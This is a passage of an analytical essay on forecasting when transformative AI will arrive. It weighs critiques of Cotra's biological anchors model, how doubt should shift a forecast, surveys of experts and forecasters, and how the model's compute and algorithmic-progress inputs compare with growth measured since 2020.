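Christiano argued more generally in the comments that anyone who says a method has not worked should compare it with another method, and he thought forecasts like Moravec's had done relatively well against the alternatives. Yudkowsky doesn't offer a better way to produce dates. He advises adopting plans that don't depend on more than two years' warning.

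### Uninformative, or too late?

Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's dates were too late. He reasoned that knowledge accumulates and developers look for methods that need less compute, so an estimate based on the best method known today should turn out too high. His imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that he cannot both call her date too late and deny that it is an upper bound. If something like Cotra's method would work with about the compute she estimates, her date is a soft upper bound and probably too late. If her method might fail or need far more compute, her date is not a bound, but it is not predictably too late either.

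Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and separates his two claims. He argues that the biological estimate is very little help in predicting when AI will arrive. Independently of that, he expects it sooner than Cotra does, based on his own model of AI progress.

Given this concession, Yudkowsky's criticism of biological anchors no longer supports earlier dates. The record of past forecasts doesn't support them either, because on Yudkowsky's reading Moravec's mistake was to expect AI too soon, as *Biological Anchors* points out. Yudkowsky's case for a date before Cotra's therefore depends on his own view of the field. He declined to give a median year based on that view, though he admitted that he acts as if it were well before 2050. If everyone who offers a date bears the burden of proof, Yudkowsky must also justify his claim that Cotra's date is too late.

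He offered one argument to people who insist on using biology, though he called it merely clever. In 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to get AI than to rerun evolution, which he puts at about 10⁴³ operations. Modern training methods have reduced the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries should keep moving it towards that of a single brain.

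Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's model already does this, since its anchors run from evolution to a single lifetime. But to get a date from the model, a forecaster has to guess how quickly knowledge will move the compute requirement along that range, and Yudkowsky advises against trying.

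## Whether doubt about a forecast should push it later

Karnofsky deliberately puts transformative AI later than the biological anchors model does. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he says that for generic "burden of proof" reasons, he and Cotra both tend to choose more conservative dates than the ones that look most reasonable from her report alone, and that he adjusts more than she does. He adds that his case against earlier dates rests mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them, plus a burden of proof.

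Karnofsky adjusts the model's forecast only modestly. He reads the model as giving about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055 and 80% by 2100, while his own figures are about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He would get the same figure for 2100 by averaging the model's 80% with Davidson's prior of 20%, with 78% of the weight on the model, though he doesn't say he calculated it this way.

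Whether a forecaster should push a date later for the burden of proof depends on how they reached the forecast. Cotra's model goes from compute to dates without multiplying by a prior, so it makes sense to blend its output with one. But a forecaster who started from 20% and reached two-thirds with a Bayes factor of 8 has already accounted for the low prior, so pushing the date later would count it twice.

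### Humbali and maximum entropy

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character called Humbali thinks that any doubt about early dates should make them later. Yudkowsky expects AI well before 2050, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years than Cotra does. His distribution therefore has lower *entropy*, a measure of how spread out probabilities are. If *n* years are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *n* bits, which is 6.6 bits for 100 years and 16.6 for 100,000. Humbali concludes that Yudkowsky, to the extent that he might be wrong, should move towards maximum entropy and therefore a later median.

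Yudkowsky replies with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. Someone might reach it by noting that people have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and guessing that they need about as long again. This forecast is far more spread out than Cotra's, so Humbali should find it humbler. Yet it implies about a 99% chance that nobody will build AGI in the next 1,000 years. (If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 100,000 years, the chance that it arrives in the first 1,000 is 1%.) Humbali has to admit that this claim would be overconfident.

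He then says that a median of about 30 years expresses as much uncertainty as anyone can have. He thinks a later median would be overconfident because it implies that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one would be overconfident because it implies that AGI probably will. But one could defend a median of 10 or 300 years in the same way.

Maximizing entropy doesn't settle which of these medians to use, because the result depends on the scale on which compute is measured. Suppose a forecaster knows only that training TAI will take between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, the range of Cotra's medians. If she treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, her median is about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which becomes affordable in 2044 in the simplified version of Cotra's forecast. If she treats every number of FLOP as equally likely, 90% of her probability falls between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁴¹, and her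 median date is 2069. Each distribution has the greatest possible entropy on its own scale. Hardly anyone would choose the second, but they would reject it because they know that technical requirements tend to vary by multiplicative factors, not because of its entropy.

Yudkowsky doesn't accuse Open Philanthropy of arguing like Humbali. He also makes one adjustment toward a later date himself, because events have tended to take longer than he first guesses. He is correcting for an error he has noticed in his own guesses, which is different from correcting for the mere possibility of error.

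### The fallback sets the direction

Suppose a forecaster's model gives TAI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035, and she trusts the model at 70%. In the other 30% of cases she thinks it tells her nothing, and she would use some other probability, her fallback. Her overall probability is

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × fallback.

If she falls back on the 8% prior from past effort, which is for 2036 but close enough, she gets 51%. If she falls back on an 80% forecast extrapolated from recent trends, she gets 73%. She doubts her model equally in both cases, but the first fallback lowers her forecast and the second raises it.

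A sceptic who gives TAI a 2% chance by 2035, and trusts her own model equally, has to move up with either fallback.

| Model's probability by 2035 | With a fallback of 8% | With a fallback of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51% | 73% |
| 2% | 4% | 25% |

Doubt also has a limited effect. Even with a prior of zero, the first forecaster would still be at 49%. With the 8% prior, she would get down to 10% only if her trust in the model fell to about 3%. Anyone who wants to dismiss her forecast therefore has to show that the model is close to worthless, not just that it could be wrong.

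### Falling back on "no change"

When a forecast looks shaky, many people return to the usual attitude that AI of this kind is nowhere close.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives that name to the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either, and that people should "take the plunge". Cowen was discussing whether AI might destroy humanity, but Alexander says that people had long reasoned the same way about timelines, assuming AGI was far off because they had no idea when it would come.

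Alexander looked for a better version of the argument and considered three:

- **Disasters like this have a low base rate.** Perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture have left humanity alive. But Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species appeared, and says that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time. Somebody has to argue for one list over the other.
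- **There are many possible outcomes, so each is unlikely.** This depends on how finely one divides them up. By inventing more harmless scenarios, anyone could make the harmful one look as improbable as they liked.
- **Without proof, the probability is zero.** Early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet.

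His own rule is that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability. The rule doesn't work for timelines. A forecaster who knows nothing about when transformative AI will arrive would have to give 50% to arrival by 2035 and 50% to arrival by 2060, which implies that there is no chance of it arriving between those years.

One defence of Cowen is that his argument counts against any *particular* future, since so many are possible. That has some force against a detailed story about how AI will develop, but much less against "TAI by 2060", which covers a huge number of such stories. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called the exchange "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise and the other does the reverse. Other readers pointed out that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists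 more optimistic. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks nobody can forecast AGI has no grounds for giving it less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within ten years.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that many bad-faith critics of Cotra's model committed the fallacy of treating the chance that it was wrong as a reason to keep believing that nothing unusual would happen soon. The model does now seem to have been wrong, but because it forecast transformative AI too late rather than too early.

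"No change" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the economy keeps growing at 3% a year, or that AI keeps improving as fast as it has been. If AI keeps improving for long enough, the two may be incompatible.

The prior from past effort avoids this ambiguity because it is a number, but it leaves out what AI systems can do. That suits a forecaster who distrusts every judgement about AI's abilities. Someone who distrusts only one compute model still knows that machines can write software and prove theorems, and should choose a fallback that reflects this.

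### Who has to argue that a trend will break?

By 1995, engineers had been doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. Predicting another ten years of it meant making a fairly confident claim about an unfamiliar future, but most people would have asked for an argument from anyone who predicted that it was about to stop. The same reasoning supports treating the continuation of measured trends as the default in AI.

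The default assumption that a trend will continue has limits, even for Moore's law. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, so miniaturisation had to end by a roughly predictable date. AI's abilities have no such known limit, but a forecaster who predicts that they will level off can still point to money, electricity or data running short.

The larger difficulty is that a trend gives a date for TAI only if one knows what level of the measured quantity is enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) extrapolate METR's data on the length of software tasks that AI can complete to estimate when AI will become an "Automated Coder", meaning that an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required task length from three years to one because a new model had impressed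 him. With his assumed doubling time of four months, that one judgement brings the date forward by about six months.

The trend also depends on which tasks one measures. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that on software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check, AI can handle tasks about 20 times as long as on METR's set. The forecaster who wrote it had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, AI can handle tasks only a half or a third as long as on METR's set.

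Some sceptics who accept the trends say that ten years ago a sensible person would have given AGI perhaps a 2% chance of arriving within the next ten years. They argue that anyone who now gives it 50% has moved from odds of 1:49 to even odds, and should be able to name evidence with a Bayes factor of 49. People who expect AGI soon answer that machines now do mathematics, programming and much else that everyone had thought would require general intelligence. The sceptics reply that this could equally show that those tasks never required it. They point out that AI systems still need vastly more examples than a person does to learn the same thing.

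The two sides are arguing about different claims. Someone who expects a measured trend to break should explain why. But someone who claims that the trend leads to TAI by a certain point has to explain why that point is enough, and the trend's smoothness doesn't show this. A trend is therefore a good fallback for someone who doubts a model's inputs, but a much weaker one for someone who doubts that current methods lead to general intelligence.

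### What experts and forecasters expect now

A forecaster could instead rely on expert opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that expert forecasts have moved from mid-century towards the near term over five years, and that prediction markets and compute-based models now centre on the 2030s. But the published dates refer to different things.

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. In its fourth survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it asked them when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 10% of those invited responded and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented,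 because those companies publish less than they used to.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute asked when most of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists, which could be later than the date it first exists. After readers objected, the institute had to correct an error about this kind of question in an earlier report.

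About 1,900 people on Metaculus have forecast the "first general AI system", which must, among other things, be able to assemble a complicated model car. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the Automated Coder estimates. It forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

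| Who | Date of forecast | Target | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
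| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The institute's median of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, and the overall median falls in the late 2050s. The same survey includes a question closer to TAI, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will by then have at least as much impact as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture.

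The two AI Impacts dates are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, yet the date for occupations is 56 years later. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. When the wording of a question can change the answer by half a century, a forecaster who defaults to expert opinion still has to choose which answer to use.

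A smaller poll shows similar tensions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. 22% said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of all respondents must expect that breakthrough within five years or think it has already happened.

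### Have forecasters been too early or too late?

If a group's forecasts keep erring in one direction, a forecaster who relies on them should correct for that. The median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023, and then 2042. Grace and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

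People who use their information well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. If these researchers expect to move their forecasts earlier again, they should do so now. Still, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and the first changed the date by only two years. The revisions also don't show that the previous dates were wrong, since nobody yet knows when machines will reach the target.

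Short-term forecasts are easier to check. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, with more than seven months left in the year. But this is only one benchmark, and experts could underestimate progress on it and still be about right about when AI will transform the economy.

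The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AGI arriving in 2027. In December 2025, the group's new model moved the Automated Coder to May 2031, about four years later than before (一色, 2026, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). Kokotajlo's personal median was then late 2029, but by April he had moved it to mid-2028. In the summer of 2026, the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. By November, all the forecasters expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

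The November change followed METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

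In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people are correcting for their earlier failure to pay attention, and that some are now overreacting.

Given this record, how people should adjust their dates depends on which forecasts they rely on when in doubt. Those who rely on surveys of researchers have some reason to move their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's dates offer less guidance, because the group moved them by about four years in one direction and then back again within twelve months.

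## How the model's inputs compare with events since 2020

Cotra's model forecast how fast the compute behind AI would grow, and six years of data now exist to check that forecast, though it is too early to check her date for TAI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compared her inputs with a 2025 report card by John Crox, who took his figures from Epoch AI. Cotra's inputs imply that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but on Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold a year.

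Crox was grading Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, published in 2023 for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson kept the premise that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. He added a feedback loop in which AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. The feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. It doesn't explain why AI outpaced the forecast, because AI had barely begun to speed up its own development when Alexander wrote.

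### Spending, prices and the length of training runs

| Yearly growth | Cotra's inputs | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra was much closer on physical compute, though the 2.8 figure covers two periods with different growth rates in her forecast. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020 to $1 billion by 2025, and then to double only every two years. Under her assumptions about prices, physical compute would grow about 3.9-fold a year until 2025 and 1.9-fold a year afterwards.

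Cotra's forecast of spending on the largest training run was, if anything, too high up to 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million. Her forecast for the following years looks too low. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, puts growth in compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so spending on the largest training run may be growing more slowly.

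Cotra's forecast for computing prices held up well. She expected a dollar to buy about 32% more computation each year, and Crox used 35%, though some of Epoch AI's data imply up to 60%.

A company that owns its chips can also get more compute from them by running them for longer. Alexander counts the length of training runs as a separate input, which Cotra and Davidson ignored. If Cotra and Davidson had been exactly right about spending and prices, longer runs would have to explain the rest of the gap in physical compute, about 30% a year. Runs can't keep lengthening at that rate, because a one-month run would grow to nearly four months after five years and more than four years after fifteen. Long before then, a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms would finish first.

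### Why the algorithmic input was too low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's OpenAI study of ImageNet. They retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the score of AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The compute required halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year.

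Cotra then slowed the rate to one halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can directly optimize for a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress toward a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She expected some readers to speed up the rate instead.

Alexander thinks the benchmark misled Cotra. He says later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019. The method of measurement also matters, even for image recognition. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for computer vision, or 2.5-fold annual progress, with an 80% interval from about 1.8-fold to 6-fold.

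### What the error does to the date

GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's anchors is near 10³⁵, so effective compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate, the number of years this takes is

12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth).

| Inputs used | Yearly growth | Years to cross twelve orders |
|---|---|---|
| All of Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Measured physical compute, Cotra's algorithms | 4.7-fold | 18 |
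| Cotra's physical compute, measured algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All measured | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the first row gives 2042, ten years before Cotra's median, because she expected growth to slow. The last row gives 2032. Correcting the algorithmic input alone accounts for nine of the ten years between the two rows.

The compute requirement has a smaller effect. If TAI takes 1,000 times as much compute as expected, it arrives about five years later at Cotra's rate and three years later at the measured rate. For TAI to arrive ten years earlier at Cotra's rate, the requirement would have to be about 370,000 times lower.

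Alexander concludes that the argument over the anchors hardly mattered, because the model's estimates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. That is true for an anchor near the middle of the range. But the medians for short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is almost 13 years at Cotra's rate and 7 at the measured one. Switching between these two anchors would change the date about as much as the algorithmic error did.

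### Later estimates of algorithmic progress

The 3-fold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of 230 models. Its data end in 2023, and newer estimates vary widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and that its score follows an S-shaped curve on either side. They then split capability into two parts:

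capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*.

*k* is how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used a single training method. *k* averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

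The estimate depends heavily on which Llama models are used. The second generation gives 4-fold progress a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a still higher estimate. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and finds algorithmic progress of 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. These figures include improvements developers make after the main training run. Some of the apparent progress may be spurious, since newer models may have seen test questions during training, or their developers may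 have tuned them to the benchmarks.

The next table combines these rates with 3.6-fold growth in physical compute.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Source | Years to cross twelve orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1-fold | Bottom of Ho and colleagues' range | 22 |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 12 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 9 |
| 16-fold | Bottom of MIRI's range | 7 |
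| 60-fold | Top of MIRI's range | 5 |

If the highest rate had applied since 2020, effective compute would have passed 10³⁵ FLOP in about 2025. The world economy has not begun to double every two and a half years, so either TAI needs more compute than that or the rate doesn't apply to Cotra's model. The second explanation is at least partly right, because MIRI measured *catch-up* progress, towards levels that earlier models had already reached. Cotra's model needs the rate of progress towards new levels, and *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, warns that this may be slower.

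Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more. But it warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by a factor of nearly ten. We can therefore be fairly confident that Cotra's 1.3 was too low as a measure of overall progress, but the correct figure is much less certain.

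### Is effective compute a single quantity?

Multiplying compute by a yearly gain from algorithms only makes sense if the gain is about the same for small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues assumed this because they lacked the data to test it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the standard networks for language before 2017, in models of up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

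Most of the other improvements they tested gave small gains that didn't grow with scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a combined gain of 21.7-fold over the LSTM, but the measured gain at small scale was 7.9-fold.

Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at the larger scale, but less than 100-fold at small scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. The gap could come from better data, other improvements they didn't test, or errors in extending the trends.

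The rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Suppose a company adopts a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input and makes training about twice as efficient, and then trains larger and larger models. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year as the models grow, while its efficiency relative to ordinary transformers doubles once and then stays the same.

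Cotra started from the methods of 2020, when developers already used transformers. Without the factor of 352 for switching from LSTMs, the 3,360-fold gain shrinks to about 9.6-fold. That is about 1.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, close to her 1.3. She may have been nearly right about network design and training recipes, and wrong mainly about gains that Gundlach and colleagues left out. Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate that the change to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. But their own experiments used tiny models, so the 1.5 figure relies on a long extrapolation.

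*GATE* acknowledges that effective compute combines different kinds of progress into one number, but keeps the concept because it is useful and major AI companies plan with it. The concept is reasonable for describing the past few years but riskier for a forecast that covers twelve orders of magnitude, since nobody knows how well today's algorithms would perform at the top of that range.

Progress in algorithms may also depend on growth in physical compute. University of Chicago researchers report in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, a slowdown in spending would slow both physical compute growth and algorithmic progress. At the measured rates, effective compute had crossed about six of the twelve orders of magnitude by 2026, and the other six would take about six more years.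 If physical compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, through cheaper chips, and algorithmic progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the remaining six would take about 20 years.

### Who noticed the weak input

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, almost any requirement becomes affordable. Alexander rejects this summary because the model still usefully calculates when that happens. Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. His broader point, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses, was right.

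Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data than she did. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress, instead of distributions that change over time.

If Cotra had given equal chances to algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold, 2-fold and 4-fold a year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude would take 22, 16 or 11 years under her assumptions about physical compute. A third of the probability would then fall around 2031. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time Alexander wrote. Her spreadsheet lets readers change the inputs, but this doesn't widen the forecast unless someone assigns probabilities to the other values.

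By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040, and Alexander guesses that she has since moved it earlier. She said the 2022 revision came mostly from thinking and talking to people rather than from events. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten found this suspicious because her dates moved in the same direction as opinion around her. The commenter suggested that social pressure may have largely settled the original date. If so, Cotra would have offset a correct figure for algorithms by adjusting something else. Yudkowsky had raised a similar suspicion. The commenter also acknowledged that Cotra made the revision before opinion shifted most, at the release of ChatGPT.

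Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice of rate, because Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one of its kind. He said her date would have been far too late even if she had rounded their rate up. The arithmetic partly supports him, since crossing twelve orders of magnitude at their 1.7-fold rate, with no adjustment, takes 18 years, still much longer than 12 years.

But *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a faster example from their study, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. That is nearly 4-fold progress a year. Had Cotra used that rate, her effective compute would have grown about 11-fold a year, almost exactly what Epoch AI's figures show. She had good reason not to base a steady trend on a single comparison that spans the invention of the transformer, but it could have justified a much wider range.

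### METR's time horizons and Cotra's

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Alexander treats the time horizon as a measurement of the horizon in Cotra's model. Since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, he rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds.

Cotra's effective horizon is how much data it takes, during training, to tell whether a change made the model better, whereas METR measures how long a task the finished model can do. A model that learns from feedback on every word may still be able to finish a day's work, so success at long tasks doesn't rule out a short effective horizon.

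METR's results don't determine the effective horizon either. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and performs 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second. By Cotra's formula, it needs about 7 × 10¹² data points. With a horizon of one second, training takes 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a few times as much as GPT-4. With a horizon of 16 hours, it takes 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which seems feasible only with better algorithms. Six years of 3-fold annual progress in algorithms would cut that figure to about 5 × 10²⁷, less than ten times what the trend in physical compute implies for a run in 2026. A model that can do 16 hours of work could thus have been trained with a short horizon, or with a fairly long one and better algorithms.

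METR's figures are more useful as a check on whether growing inputs have produced more capable systems. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores, which come from other benchmarks, predict METR's time horizons well. In 2024, the doubling time of METR's horizon fell from seven months to four, and the growth rate of the capability scores nearly doubled. However, Ho and colleagues' method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, which weakens the second result.

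METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but called measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This shows that capabilities kept rising, but not whether they were still rising at the same rate. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

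### What the growth rates cannot test

Training runs have already exceeded Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM used two and a half times that much in 2022, and GPT-4 used about 20 times as much. Neither was transformative, so a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time. Cotra had expected it to be too little, which was mainly why she raised the anchor to 10²⁸ FLOP.

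The next table shows when effective compute would reach each adjusted anchor if it grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2046 | 2034 |
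| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

The last two dates in the right-hand column are probably too early even if the anchors are correct. If spending on the largest run kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Crox used, it would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP in about 2032.

At the measured rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor in about 2024 and stood near 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026, but TAI had not arrived. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This changes the probabilities of the remaining anchors only slightly, because Cotra put little weight on such a low requirement. If a tenth of her probability lay below 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ruling out that range raises the probability of every higher requirement by only a ninth.

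Researchers have revised a non-biological part of the compute requirement, the amount of training data. Cotra assumed that data should grow about sixfold for each tenfold increase in parameters, but Gundlach and colleagues explain that a 2022 study found it should grow in proportion to parameters. Applying that rule from a billion parameters upwards gives a brain-sized network about 12 times as much data as Cotra assumed. This raises the three neural network anchors about tenfold, which delays them by a year at the measured growth rate.

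Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model shows how much the forecast still depends on the compute requirement. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date of AGI from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², measured with 2022 algorithms, which brought the date to about 2030. Alexander takes that result as a sign that the framework was sound. Crox derived the lower requirement from two estimates, neither of which uses the computation in a brain: his judgment that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and Davidson's guess that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute.

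Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors fit both AI's progress since 2020 and how far it "subjectively feels" AI still has to go. That is a judgement about how much progress remains, and measuring the pace of progress can't confirm it. The brain's FLOP/s, the size of network needed to match it and the effective horizon remain as uncertain as they were in 2020. To test them, someone would have to build TAI and count the compute it took. Until then, the past six years are about equally consistent with TAI requiring 10³¹ FLOP or 10³⁸ FLOP.

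## How sure one must be before acting on a timeline

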